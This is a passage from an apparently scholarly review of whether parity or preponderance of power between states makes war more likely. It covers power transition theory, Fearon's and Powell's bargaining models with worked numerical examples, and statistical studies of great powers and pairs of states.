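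In one of the four peaceful cases, Spain challenged Portugal's lead in exploration and trade in the 1490s. The pope arbitrated, and in 1494 the two crowns agreed to divide newly discovered lands between them. According to the Belfer Center, they avoided war because neither could easily afford one, both remembered an earlier stalemate, and both feared excommunication. This case suggests that an outside authority can sometimes prevent a transition from turning violent.

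Hanania (2021) objects that the project has unclear definitions, including that of a rising power, omits other causes of war and suffers from selection bias. The project counts Sweden as the challenger to the Habsburgs in the seventeenth century after its army grew from 15,000 to 45,000 men between 1590 and 1630. That growth was rapid, but it does not show that Sweden was near parity with the Habsburgs, as power transition theory would require. The project also counts England as the challenger to the Dutch Republic, although the Belfer Center's own summary reports that Dutch dominance survived their wars.

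The cases also cover very different lengths of time. The Habsburg-Ottoman case includes wars from 1526 to 1699, and two neighbouring empires might well fight at some point in 173 years even if neither was rising. The 75 percent rate doesn't show that a power shift raises the risk of war, because it isn't compared with the rate for similar rivalries in which relative power was stable.

The Belfer Center replies in its *Resources and Methodology* that it tried to include every case since 1500 in which a rising power challenged a major ruling power. But what counts as a case is partly a matter of judgement. Graduate students and faculty at New York University repeated the exercise and found 21 cases, then removed three that they attributed mainly to dynastic or religious rivalry because they thought these had little bearing on the United States and China. With so few cases, such choices can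 change the result. Adding four peaceful transitions to Allison's list, for example, would lower the rate of war from 75 to 60 percent.

Organski predicted China's rise in 1958, but Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that he was cautious about predicting a great-power war between China and the United States.

### A world with one dominant power

If near-equality between the strongest states is dangerous, a state with no close rival should make the world safer. The publisher's description of *Parity and War*, Kugler and Lemke's collection of studies extending *The War Ledger*, claims that effective American leadership could ensure peace for the next century. William Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) makes a more detailed case. It argues that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States led by so much in both economic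 and military power that no other state could hope to replace it soon. In his view, this lead removed the rivalry over who leads the system. It also made lesser powers less likely to compete with one another, because the United States could support one side and opposing it would be expensive.

Wohlforth also expected this distribution of power to last. Oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, while a rising state in Europe or Asia has strong neighbours that would probably act against it before it could match the United States.

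Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that Wohlforth had mainly explained why great powers do not fight each other. A unipolar system has only one great power, so it cannot have a war between great powers, but the dominant power can still fight weaker states, and weaker states can fight each other. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those two decades were less than a tenth of the country's history but more than a quarter of its time at war.

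Monteiro traces these wars to the lack of a rival superpower. During the Cold War, a state that opposed the United States could look to the Soviet Union for protection. Without that protection, such a state may seek nuclear weapons or refuse to disarm, which the dominant power may see as a threat. The weaker state may fight despite poor odds if it expects one concession to lead to further demands.

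Iraq is a difficult case for the idea that weak states concede. In 1991 it was far weaker than the United States and its allies, but it refused to leave Kuwait. A defender of Blainey could reply that Iraq's leaders doubted America's willingness to accept casualties, so the two sides still disagreed about their bargaining power. That is plausible, but it means a large gap in resources is not enough to produce the agreement his argument depends on.

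Monteiro's count of 13 years at war also depends on what counts as war. Eleven of them were 2001 to 2011, when American troops in Afghanistan and later Iraq mostly fought insurgents after defeating the governments. Four wars between the United States and other states began in the 22 years. All four were against much weaker opponents, and none became a war between major powers.

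## The case that the terms of the bargain matter more than the balance

Both sides of the debate about parity start from the odds of victory, while *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and property whoever wins. Two governments that could foresee a war's likely result would therefore both gain by agreeing on something close to that result without fighting. Fearon argued that an explanation of war has to show what prevents such a deal. A government that expects to gain from war may still gain more from a settlement. Anarchy leaves states free to attack, but it does not explain why they would fight rather than settle.

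Economists who study litigation similarly ask why any case goes to trial, since parties who expect roughly the same verdict can usually save money by settling.

### The range of deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB.

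- A can expect p − cA from war, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than that.
- B can expect 1 − p − cB from war, so it prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + cB.

Every split that gives A between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better for both states than war. Scholars call this the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, which is positive as long as fighting costs anything. If war costs each side 0.1, the range looks like this at different odds:

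| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both sides prefer to war | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.2 |

A change in relative power shifts the range of deals both sides would accept but does not narrow it. Two equal states have as much room for a deal as a strong state and a weak one, so parity alone does not explain why states go to war or stay at peace.

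### When the existing division no longer fits

States usually bargain over something that one or both of them already hold. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, called a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the existing division, or status quo. If q is A's current share, A is dissatisfied when p − cA is greater than q, and B is dissatisfied when q is greater than p + cB. With costs of 0.1 each, four cases show how this works:

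| A's chance of winning | A's current share | What A expects from war | B's current share | What B expects from war | Who prefers war to the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Neither |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A |

If A and B are equally likely to win a war, both accept any status quo that gives A between 40 and 60 percent of the territory. If A holds 70 percent, B would rather fight, even though the odds are still even. When A has an 80 percent chance of winning and already holds 80 percent of the territory, neither state wants a war, despite the imbalance of power.

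If the two states agree on the odds and neither likes risk for its own sake, they cannot both be dissatisfied. Their expected payoffs from war would have to add up to more than the whole territory is worth, and war only makes the total smaller.

A dissatisfied state does not have to fight, either. In the second case, A can hand over 0.1 of the territory. B then has the 0.4 it could expect from war, and A keeps 0.6, more than the 0.4 it could expect from fighting. If each government knows the other's costs and odds, the satisfied one always prefers such a concession to war. A mismatch between power and benefits gives one state a reason to demand change, but war also requires something that stops the other from meeting the demand.

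### How the risk of war grows with the mismatch

In Powell's model, uncertainty about the costs of war can prevent a peaceful settlement. Both states know each side's odds of winning, but neither knows how much the other would suffer in a war. They take turns making offers until one of them accepts or attacks. The satisfied state has to decide how much to concede. A larger concession is more likely to prevent an attack, but it leaves that state with less.

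For example, suppose that A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war but holds half the territory. B believes that A's cost of war is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If B offers nothing, A attacks whenever its cost is below 0.3, so the risk of war is 30 percent. If B's cost of war is 0.2, B accepts this risk and offers nothing. If B's cost is 0.6, B does best by raising A's share to 0.6, which cuts the risk to 20 percent. Averaged over all the costs B might have, the risk of war is 21 percent.

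When both states' costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the general formula is simple. If m is the mismatch, the difference between A's chance of winning and its current share, the probability of war is m − m² for mismatches of up to one half:

| Mismatch between power and benefits | Probability of war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 21% |
| 0.5 or more | 25% |

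These percentages depend on the assumed spread of costs. If both sides knew that war would cost each of them at least 0.1, a mismatch of 0.1 would carry no risk. But Powell shows that, for any spread of costs, the risk is lowest when power and benefits match, provided neither state likes gambling.

Power has two opposing effects in this model. As B becomes weaker, it is more willing to accept any particular demand, which is the effect Organski stressed. But A also demands more of a weaker opponent, which is what balance-of-power theorists worry about. The model also makes precise Gilpin's idea of a mismatch between power and benefits.

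### How this could explain contradictory findings

By the mid-1990s, some studies had found that parity made war less likely, others that it made war more likely, and others that it made no difference. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that parity was stabilizing in the nineteenth century and destabilizing in the twentieth. Powell suggested that leaving the status quo out of the analysis could explain part of the disagreement.

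The formula shows how this could happen. Three hypothetical sets of disputes each include evenly matched pairs of states and pairs in which state A has an 80 percent chance of winning. The sets differ only in how the states divided the territory beforehand.

| Existing division | Risk of war at even odds | Risk of war when A's chance is 80% | What a researcher would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds half in every pair | 0% | 21% | Parity keeps the peace |
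| A holds 80% in every pair | 21% | 0% | Parity brings war |
| Half the pairs of each kind | 10.5% | 10.5% | Parity makes no difference |

The same process produces the wars in all three sets. A researcher who records only relative power would get a different answer from each set, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not help.

This shows only that an omitted variable could explain the contradiction. The studies also differ in their measures of power, their definitions of conflict and the states they cover. To explain the reversal that Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found, someone would have to show that equally powerful states divided benefits more evenly in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth.

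### Private information and the incentive to bluff

Fearon argued that only two mechanisms convincingly explain why rational governments fail to reach a deal that both would prefer. One is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. Leaders know things about their own forces and willingness to fight that their opponents do not. Leaders could share this information, but a government that wants better terms has a reason to exaggerate.

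Suppose the odds are even, war would cost A 0.1, and A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25. A resolute B, with the lower cost, would fight rather than let A have more than 0.55. A reluctant B would let A have up to 0.75. If A demands 0.55, it is certain to get it. If A demands 0.75, it is equally likely to get 0.75 or a war worth 0.4, for an average of 0.575. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a 50 percent risk of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that it is resolute, because a reluctant B would announce the same thing.

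Sometimes a government has reason to hide its strength instead. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a very low opinion of Japan's army. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, suggests that Japan's deliberate secrecy may have caused this. Showing Russia what the army could do might have won Japan better terms, but it would also have helped Russia prepare.

Uncertainty about costs or resolve need not depend on the balance of power, though the claim that states are most uncertain when they are nearly equal may hold for errors in counting soldiers. If A's chance of winning in the example above falls from 50 to 20 percent, its safe demand becomes 0.25 and its risky demand 0.45. The risky demand still gives A a higher average payoff (0.275 against 0.25), and the risk of war is still 50 percent.

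States may also watch their closest rivals more carefully than weak ones, which would make their errors smaller near equality. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay raised a more basic objection in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). If a government sees that an equally strong rival is ready to fight, it learns that the rival has some reason for confidence and should lower its estimate of its own chances. Fey and Ramsay showed that two rational governments with the same initial beliefs would not fight out of mutual optimism alone if either could choose to settle. Real leaders may not draw this inference, but then their poor reasoning helps cause the war along with the balance of power.

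The example with the two demands also shows why theorists disagree about whether power matters. A's demand rises and falls with its odds by just enough to leave the risk unchanged. Demands adjusted in the same way in an early model of Fearon's, and he concluded that the risk of war did not depend on the distribution of power. Powell attributes their different results to the rules of bargaining. In Fearon's model, one state presents the other with a *fait accompli* that stands unless the other goes to war. In Powell's, the old division stays in place until both agree to change it, so a state that already has a fair share has little reason to run risks.

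Private information does not explain every war well. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), points out that fighting reveals what each side can do, so wars that begin because the sides lack this information should end once they have learned it. But 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years.

Powell also questions this explanation for the war between Britain and Germany. In the 1930s British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly to try to satisfy him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became more certain about his aims and more willing to fight. Hitler was unsure whether Britain would defend Poland, and Powell accepts that this may have affected when the war began. But he thinks Britain and Germany would probably have fought eventually even if both had known everything about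 each other.

Even where private information explains wars in general, it may not help much to explain particular ones. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If an outside observer could tell which disputes would end in war, the governments involved could probably tell too, and could adjust their demands.

### Shifting power and promises that nobody can enforce

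The other mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side could later break it. It can cause a preventive war even when both governments are fully informed.

Suppose a territory yields 100 a year and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that. B has a 60 percent chance of winning today, so it can expect 48 a year if it fights now. Next year A's chance of winning will rise from 40 to 70 percent. From then on, A could expect 56 a year from fighting and will not accept less, which leaves B with at most 44. A can offer B the whole 100 this year. That is 52 more than B expects from war this year, enough to offset 13 years of losing 4 a year. If B cares enough about the years after that, it attacks now.

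Both would be better off if A promised B 50 a year forever. B would get more than 48, and A would get much more than the 32 it can expect from a war today. But A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong, and nobody can force it to.

If both states care a great deal about the future, war is unavoidable in this example when the odds shift by more than 25 percentage points, whatever the starting point. A state whose chance of winning rises from 10 to 40 percent could provoke a preventive war while it is still weaker. A state that goes from 45 to 55 percent overtakes its rival, but the shift is too small to make war worthwhile. Overtaking is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for preventive war in this model, although a state that overtakes its rival may also have been rising quickly.

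Powell emphasized shifts that are large and rapid. Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they last long enough. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points a year for ten years, from 40 to 90 percent. No single year's change is big enough to cause a war. But after ten years A could expect 72 a year from fighting, which leaves B at most 28, 20 less than it can expect from a war today. By giving B the whole 100 in each of the ten years, A could make up for 26 years of B's later losses. If the same rise happened in a single year, A could make up for less than three years of losses. A slow rise gives the two states more time to arrange compensation, so it leads to war only if the declining state looks far ahead.

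The same reasoning applies to the advantage of striking first. Suppose two equal states each have a 65 percent chance of winning if they attack and 35 percent if they wait. Each can expect 52 a year from attacking first, so together they would need 104 to accept peace, but there is only 100 to divide. Waiting shifts power to the other side, much as a rival's economic growth does before a preventive war.

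Concessions can also shift power if the disputed territory has military value, as the Golan Heights do. Each concession then makes the next demand harder to resist. In a 1996 paper that Powell discusses, Fearon found that the weaker side still gives way bit by bit, and the states never fight, if each small piece of land adds only a little power. They may fight if a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes the odds of winning a war. How abrupt the change has to be depends on which state has the stronger bargaining position.

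In these examples, power shifts for reasons that neither state can control, or as a by-product of their bargaining. Governments also choose to become stronger, for example by developing nuclear weapons. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that such choices do not lead to war if rivals can see them, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the government from arming. But if a government can arm in secret, its rival may attack on suspicion, and may be wrong. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The two countries were nowhere near parity, and Iraq did not have the weapons programmes that the United States said it had.

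Peace can also become too expensive even when power is not shifting. If two states spend a quarter of their combined resources on deterring each other and a war would destroy only a fifth, at least one of them may prefer a war that would end the spending. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

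### When military and political power diverge

Powell's 1996 model treats the existing division as given. In *A Theory of Power Wars* (2020), Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari explain it by political power, which they define as the advantage that existing institutions give a state or group. They argue that institutions change slowly in peacetime but can change quickly after a war. A group's political power can therefore fall well behind its military power. They cite the Houthis in Yemen as a group with considerable military strength and little political representation.

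In the simplest version of their model, each side's share of the benefits in peacetime equals its political power, and its chance of winning a war equals its military power. Only a side with less political than military power has a reason to attack, and it attacks if the cost of war is low enough. If the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of war equals the gap between that side's military and political power. A group with 60 percent of the military power and 40 percent of the political power therefore attacks with a probability of 20 percent. In Powell's model, the same gap leads to war only 16 percent of the time, because the satisfied side can prevent some attacks by making concessions.

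The result changes when the two sides look ahead and a war may not be decisive. Winning a battle then increases the winner's political power as well as its military power, so a strong side may fight even if it already has its proportionate share. Suppose A has 70 percent of both kinds of power, and an indecisive war would move 15 percentage points of political power to the winner. A's political and military power match, but A still attacks if the cost of war is below 0.12. If both sides have half of each kind of power, neither has this incentive. Parity therefore regains some importance in Herrera and colleagues' model, where a match between power and benefits is safest when power is also equal.

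In the model, war is also more likely to continue into a second round if the politically weaker side is militarily stronger and political power is more uneven than military power. If that side wins the first round, its military power grows more than its political power, so its grievance gets worse. Even when the two sides can bargain over each period's benefits, war can still happen in the first period because they cannot make binding agreements about future power. Herrera and colleagues also report that conflict was more common among neighbouring states with a larger mismatch between military and political power, but they use national income as a proxy for political power.

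### Where the bargaining model is weakest

The bargaining model treats each state as a single actor, but the people who choose war often do not suffer its losses. Fearon set this problem aside but thought it was very important in practice. Powell shows how it can prevent a deal. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of whatever its country wins if it stays in office and 20 percent if it loses office. In peacetime it has an even chance of staying, so it can expect half of any settlement. War would destroy a tenth of the prize, but the country has an 80 percent chance of winning, and victory would raise the government's chance of staying in office to 90 percent. The government can therefore expect about 53 percent of the original prize from war, compared with 50 percent from a settlement that gave its country the entire prize.

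A second assumption is that states can divide what they are fighting over. Two princes cannot both have the same throne, and believers may refuse to share a holy place. Fearon accepted that indivisibility could cause war in principle but doubted that it often does, because states can compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. Powell argued that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over the throne, both sides would do better to hold a lottery that gives A a 60 percent chance of getting it. The lottery would also suit leaders who like to gamble, since it offers the same odds as war without the destruction. But the loser could refuse to accept the result, which makes this another commitment problem.

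Powell's 1996 model also includes only two states and holds their relative power constant. It therefore does not test Wright's argument about coalitions.

The status quo is the hardest part of the theory to observe. A researcher can estimate how much land a state holds, but not easily how much it values that land or what else it wants. In May 1939, Germany's public dispute with Poland was largely about Danzig, but Hitler told his commanders, "It is not Danzig that is at stake", and said that he wanted living space in the east. The mismatch between German power and German benefits was small if measured by Danzig alone, but enormous if measured by what Hitler wanted.

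Powell admitted that his model shows why researchers need to account for the status quo but not how to measure it. He found that if states are neutral about risk, one existing measure, by Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman, in effect assumes an even split in every dispute. Without an independent measure, the model has the same circularity problem as power transition theory.

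## What the statistical record shows

Few researchers have a usable measure of the status quo, so most statistical studies test the simpler question of whether conflict is more common when power is equal. Some compare periods of history, treating the great powers as one system, while others compare pairs of states. The two approaches have produced different answers.

### Comparing periods of history

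The best-known comparison of periods is *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972) by Singer, Bremer and Stuckey. They measured how unevenly the great powers shared capabilities at the start of each five-year period, then compared this with the amount of war in the years that followed. In the nineteenth century, less war followed when the great powers were more equal, but the pattern reversed in the twentieth.

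Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* describes data on the great powers, a group that had between four and eight members at different times. The readings run from 1815 to 1965, with a few moved by a year or two to avoid the middle of a world war. The main measure of war is nation-months, so two great powers that fight for ten months add 20.

The measure of inequality, called CON, is calculated from each great power's share of the group's total capabilities. For n powers, CON is the square root of [(the sum of the squared shares − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]. It is 0 when all the powers have equal shares and 1 when one power has all the capabilities.

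This index does not measure parity between the strongest states. Suppose that two of five great powers have 40 percent of the total each and the other three split the remaining 20 percent equally. The index is 0.41. If instead one power has 52 percent and the others have 12 percent each, the index is 0.40. The values are almost the same, but a power transition theorist would call the first system dangerous because it has two equal leaders, and the second safe because a single state dominates.

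The reversal between centuries also rests on little data. The record has about 30 five-year readings, or only about 15 per century. The two world wars account for most of the nation-months of war in the twentieth century, and a different pattern before either war could have changed the result. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey thought that equality made leaders uncertain, and that this uncertainty encouraged restraint in one century and war in the other. That is possible, but it mostly describes the reversal without explaining why the effect of uncertainty changed.

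### Frequent wars and large wars

Wayman used the same data to separate how often wars began from how large they became. He called the system bipolar in power when the two strongest states had more than half of the great powers' capabilities. Power was more spread out 34 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the great powers' wars against other states began in those years. That is slightly fewer than expected by chance, but the difference is not statistically significant.

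The wars differed much more in size. Three-quarters of those that began when power was spread out were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began under bipolarity were small. The relationship is weaker but in the same direction when Wayman uses different cutoffs.

In *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, Mansfield (1992) counted wars and found that they were most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, and less frequent when its concentration was very low or very high. Neither balance-of-power theory nor its rival predicts this inverted U, because both imply that the risk of war moves in one direction as power becomes more concentrated.

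Studies that fit a straight line to a curve of this shape can contradict each other. Suppose that great powers start one war per decade when concentration is low, three when it is moderate and one when it is high. A researcher with data from only the low to moderate range will conclude that concentration causes war, while one with data from only the moderate to high range will conclude that it prevents war.

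The studies' different measures of war are a likelier source of their disagreement than Mansfield's curve. The Second World War counts as a small number of outbreaks but an enormous number of nation-months. The curve also doesn't fit the dates of the reversal between the centuries well. Wayman reports that concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War. These twentieth-century readings lie at the end of the curve where Mansfield found few wars.

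Mansfield also split concentration into two parts, the number of major powers and the inequality among them. Both were related to war, but the effect of each depended on the other. Making three major powers more equal may therefore have a different effect from making six more equal, and a single index of concentration does not capture the difference.

Wayman measured how far the great powers had formed into alliance blocs and found almost no correlation between this and CON (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). When the blocs loosened, less war tended to follow in the twentieth century (a correlation of −0.48), but more war tended to follow in the nineteenth (0.31). Wayman suggests that rising hostility in the nineteenth century led states to leave their blocs to keep their options open, and then led to war, but he didn't have the data to test this.

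The answer can also depend on which states are counted. Bueno de Mesquita counted blocs among all states and found that twentieth-century wars were larger when there were more blocs. Wayman found the opposite, counting blocs only among the great powers. According to Wayman, a cluster of Finland and Mongolia had as much weight as NATO in Bueno de Mesquita's 1960 figure. Nearly four decades after the original study, Ray and Bentley (2010), in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, still used the subtitle "Is There a Connection?"

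### Comparing pairs of states

Pairs of states provide far more observations than periods do, and they are closer to what theories of parity describe. Erich Weede ran an early test in 1976 on neighbouring Asian states in the 1950s and 1960s. He chose them because he thought they had more irreconcilable conflicts of interest than neighbours elsewhere, and fewer outside arrangements to contain those conflicts. This makes peace between them more informative, because two states with nothing to fight about will stay at peace whatever their relative power.

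Weede argued that only overwhelming preponderance, which he set at ten to one, greatly reduces the risk of war. The data mostly supported this, but the result was statistically significant only when he combined preponderance with other explanations.

Weede's cut-off was a power ratio of ten to one, so his comparison group includes pairs at six to one as well as pairs at one to one. His finding therefore supports the view that extreme inequality brings peace, but it does not show that equal pairs are more dangerous than moderately unequal ones.

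Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, extended the comparison to all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. He tested seven conditions that scholars had linked to the outbreak of war, first one at a time and then together. In his final analysis, the conditions that made a pair prone to war were, in declining order of importance:

1. The two states were neighbours.
2. They were not allied.
3. They did not have advanced economies.
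4. They were not democracies.
5. Neither was overwhelmingly stronger than the other.
6. At least one was a major power.

Relative power therefore mattered, but less than several factors that balance-of-power theorists had paid less attention to. Bremer concluded that the findings might favour the idealist prescription for peace over the realist one.

The ranking depends on which conditions are tested together. Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, compares Bremer's results at each stage. When Bremer tested the seven conditions together instead of separately, a large power difference rose from last place to fifth, and alliances went from making war more likely to making it less likely. When he added the presence of a world leader in a 1993 article, democracy became the most important factor for war, ahead of proximity, and alliances no longer had a significant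 effect.

Bremer's 1992 article is inconsistent about how relative power affects the likelihood of war. Its tables and conclusion imply that war is less likely when one state is overwhelmingly more powerful than the other, but one sentence in the text states the reverse. Ray had trouble working out which was correct and decided that the tables and conclusion were right.

Statistical practice has also changed since 1992. Two states at peace this year will probably be at peace next year, so treating fifty peaceful years as fifty independent pieces of evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. By the time *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (Buhaug 2005) re-examined Bremer's work with newer data, researchers could no longer publish this kind of study without dealing with the problem.

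### What later models found

Ray also collected twelve later models of conflict between pairs, published from 1993 to 2002. Eleven reported a result for the capability ratio. Eight were negative, two were not statistically significant and one was positive. A negative result normally means that pairs fight less as the gap between them grows, so most of these models support the view that parity is dangerous.

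Eight out of eleven is less decisive than it sounds. Bruce Russett or John Oneal helped produce six of the twelve models, and researchers in this field use much the same records of disputes. The models also define their variables differently. If a researcher codes the ratio so that a higher number means greater equality, a positive result supports the same conclusion as the negative ones.

Most of the models were about disputes, not wars, and a factor that affects one may not affect the other. In Bremer's 1993 results, for example, pairs of allies were less likely to get into disputes but no less likely to go to war.

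Most of the models tested whether democracies avoid fighting each other and included the capability ratio as one of many controls. Ray objects that researchers often add control variables only because journals expect them. If the estimate for relative power shifts after a researcher adds trade, alliances and distance all at once, nobody can tell which of the three caused the change.

### Rivals and great powers already in dispute

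Most pairs of states have little reason to fight, so a comparison of all pairs includes many in which relative power could hardly matter. Daniel Geller avoided this problem in *Power Differentials and War in Rival Dyads* (1993) by studying 456 disputes between 1816 and 1986 among enduring rivals, which are pairs of states with long-running hostility and repeated disputes. He examined both the balance of power at the time of a dispute and whether that balance was changing. Parity and shifts toward it were about twice as likely as preponderance to be associated with war.

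A doubled risk can still be low. For example, if 5 percent of disputes between unequal rivals became wars, and the rate were twice as high for equal rivals, 90 percent of disputes between equal rivals would still end without war.

Geller's sample also consists of disputes that had already started. Equal rivals might get into fewer disputes because each respects the other's strength, and quarrel only when the stakes are high. Those disputes would become wars more often even if equality had no effect on escalation. His result is therefore good evidence about which disputes are likely to become wars, but weaker evidence about whether equal rivals are more likely to go to war overall.

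In *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989* (2003), Moul also studied states that were already in dispute and reported very strong evidence that approximate parity encouraged war between them. His 1985 study had found something similar for European great powers that were not separated by geography. In the later article, he covered a longer period and criticized how other researchers had framed the question.

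Moul's main objection is that studies of pairs of states ignore the political setting. In 1866, for example, Austria was fighting both Prussia and Italy, so comparing Austria with Prussia alone ignores the troops Austria needed against Italy. Such omissions could make an unequal contest look equal, or the reverse.

He also thinks researchers overlook geography and political incapacity. Two great powers with equal resources may be unable to reach each other with an army. A government in the middle of a revolution may be unable to use the people and factories counted as its resources. In both cases, a researcher would record an equal pair at peace, although neither state could have fought the war that equality supposedly encourages or prevents.

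The other distortion he identifies is mixing balances of power with "balances of terror", meaning nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union remained at peace as their capabilities became more equal. An ordinary data set counts those decades as evidence that parity is safe, but if each side's ability to retaliate kept the peace, they provide little evidence about parity in conventional strength.

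These sensible corrections strengthen Moul's finding, but they require judgement about which alliances would have held and which governments were incapable of fighting. Great powers have fought few wars with each other, so a handful of these judgements could affect the result. The finding applies only to great powers in dispute, and doesn't show that two equal minor states are at greater risk.

### Looking for uncertainty near parity

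If parity leads to conflict because equal states misjudge each other, there should be some sign of this beyond a higher rate of conflict. William Reed looked for one in *Information, Power, and War* (2003) by examining how unpredictable the start of disputes was, as well as how often they started.

Models of conflict usually give each pair of states a score based on known factors, such as distance and alliances, and add a random part for everything else. A dispute begins if the total crosses a threshold. In standard models, the random part varies by the same amount for every pair. Reed let it vary more or less depending on the balance of power. If equal states are less certain about each other, disputes between them should be harder to predict, so the random part should vary more near parity. Reed's results supported this prediction.

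Because disputes are rare, a small change in this variation can have a large effect on how often they occur. Suppose the known factors leave a pair two units short of the threshold for a dispute. If the random part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it pushes the pair over the threshold about 2.3 percent of the time. Raising the standard deviation to 1.25, with the known factors unchanged, more than doubles that risk, to about 5.5 percent.

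Reed's method measures what the researcher cannot predict, which may differ from what the leaders did not know. Two governments might understand each other's strength perfectly while the researcher lacks data on how they divided a disputed territory. If such missing information matters more for equal pairs, the random part will vary more near parity even if the leaders misjudged nothing. The pattern Reed found fits the uncertainty argument, but Powell's argument about the status quo could also explain it.

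Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, points out that equally matched pairs of states also differ in their overall strength. Two very strong states can have the same capability ratio as two very weak ones, but a war between the strong ones could do far more harm. Crisher argues that this makes the harm harder to foresee, so strong states are more likely to make bargaining mistakes and get into disputes. Once a dispute begins, though, even limited military action by a strong opponent shows how much harm it is willing and able to cause, which should help the two sides settle before the dispute gets worse.

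Crisher tested the argument on relatively balanced pairs of states from 1946 to 2001. As he expected, stronger pairs were more likely to get into conflict but less likely to escalate it. These effects partly cancel out, so strong and weak pairs could have disputes at very different rates but go to war at nearly the same rate.

Justin Conrad brought alliances back into the comparison in *How Democratic Alliances Solve the Power Parity Problem*, arguing that alliances with democracies can offset the danger of parity between two states. This answers part of Moul's complaint, because what two governments expect from a fight depends on who might join it. Two states could be equal in measured power while both know that only one has reliable allies.

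### Why a larger gap can bring more risk

Crisher's finding that stronger pairs get into more conflict raises a problem for studies of unbalanced pairs. Hegre (2008) argues in *Gravitating toward War* that most research on conflict between states does not properly account for their size. Large and powerful states are better able to fight and have stronger incentives to do so. They can send forces further, for example, and have interests in more places.

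Hegre applied George Zipf's gravity model to conflict between states. In Zipf's model, contact between two cities rises with their populations and falls with the distance between them. Hegre reports that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor identified in statistical studies of pairs of states.

Hegre found that unequal pairs of states fight less once size is taken into account, which appears to support the view that preponderance brings peace. But the ratio between two states can change only if at least one of them gains or loses power. If the stronger state grows, the wider gap lowers the risk of conflict while the additional power raises it. Hegre found that the second effect was larger, so a one-sided increase in power raises the risk overall.

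An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose all pairs of states are the same distance apart, and the risk of conflict is proportional to the product of the two states' power raised to 0.6, multiplied by the ratio of the stronger to the weaker raised to −0.2. The table sets the risk for two states with one unit of power each at 1.

| Power of the two states | Effect of size | Effect of the ratio | Relative risk |
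|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.52 | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.30 | 0.76 | 1.74 |
| 2 and 2 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 2.30 |

Two of the pairs, one with powers of 4 and 1 and the other with 2 and 2, have the same product, so only their ratios differ. The unequal pair is safer, as preponderance theorists would expect. But if the stronger state in the second row doubles its power from 2 to 4, the risk rises from 1.32 to 1.74, even though the gap between the states widens.

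The risk therefore depends on how the gap widens. If two states have 2 units of power each and one loses half of its power, the risk falls from 2.30 to 1.32, because both effects lower it. If one doubles its power instead, the ratio is also 2 to 1, but the risk rises to 3.03. A government that arms in the hope that superiority will bring peace would be considering only the ratio.

This result depends on the size effect being larger than the ratio effect. If the exponents in the example were instead 0.2 for size and −0.6 for the ratio, the stronger state's growth would make the pair safer. Hegre's data suggest that size has the larger effect, but they do not show whether gaining power causes the additional conflict or whether states that expect conflict build up their power.

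Leaving out size can also make studies of parity contradict each other. In the example, a researcher who compares the unequal pair (4 and 1) with two small equal states (1 and 1) will find that parity is safer, while one who compares it with two medium-sized equals (2 and 2) will find that parity is more dangerous, even though the same process produced both sets of data. Studies of all the world's states include many pairs of small equals and studies of great powers include none, so we should not expect them to agree unless they account for size.

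### How far the studies agree

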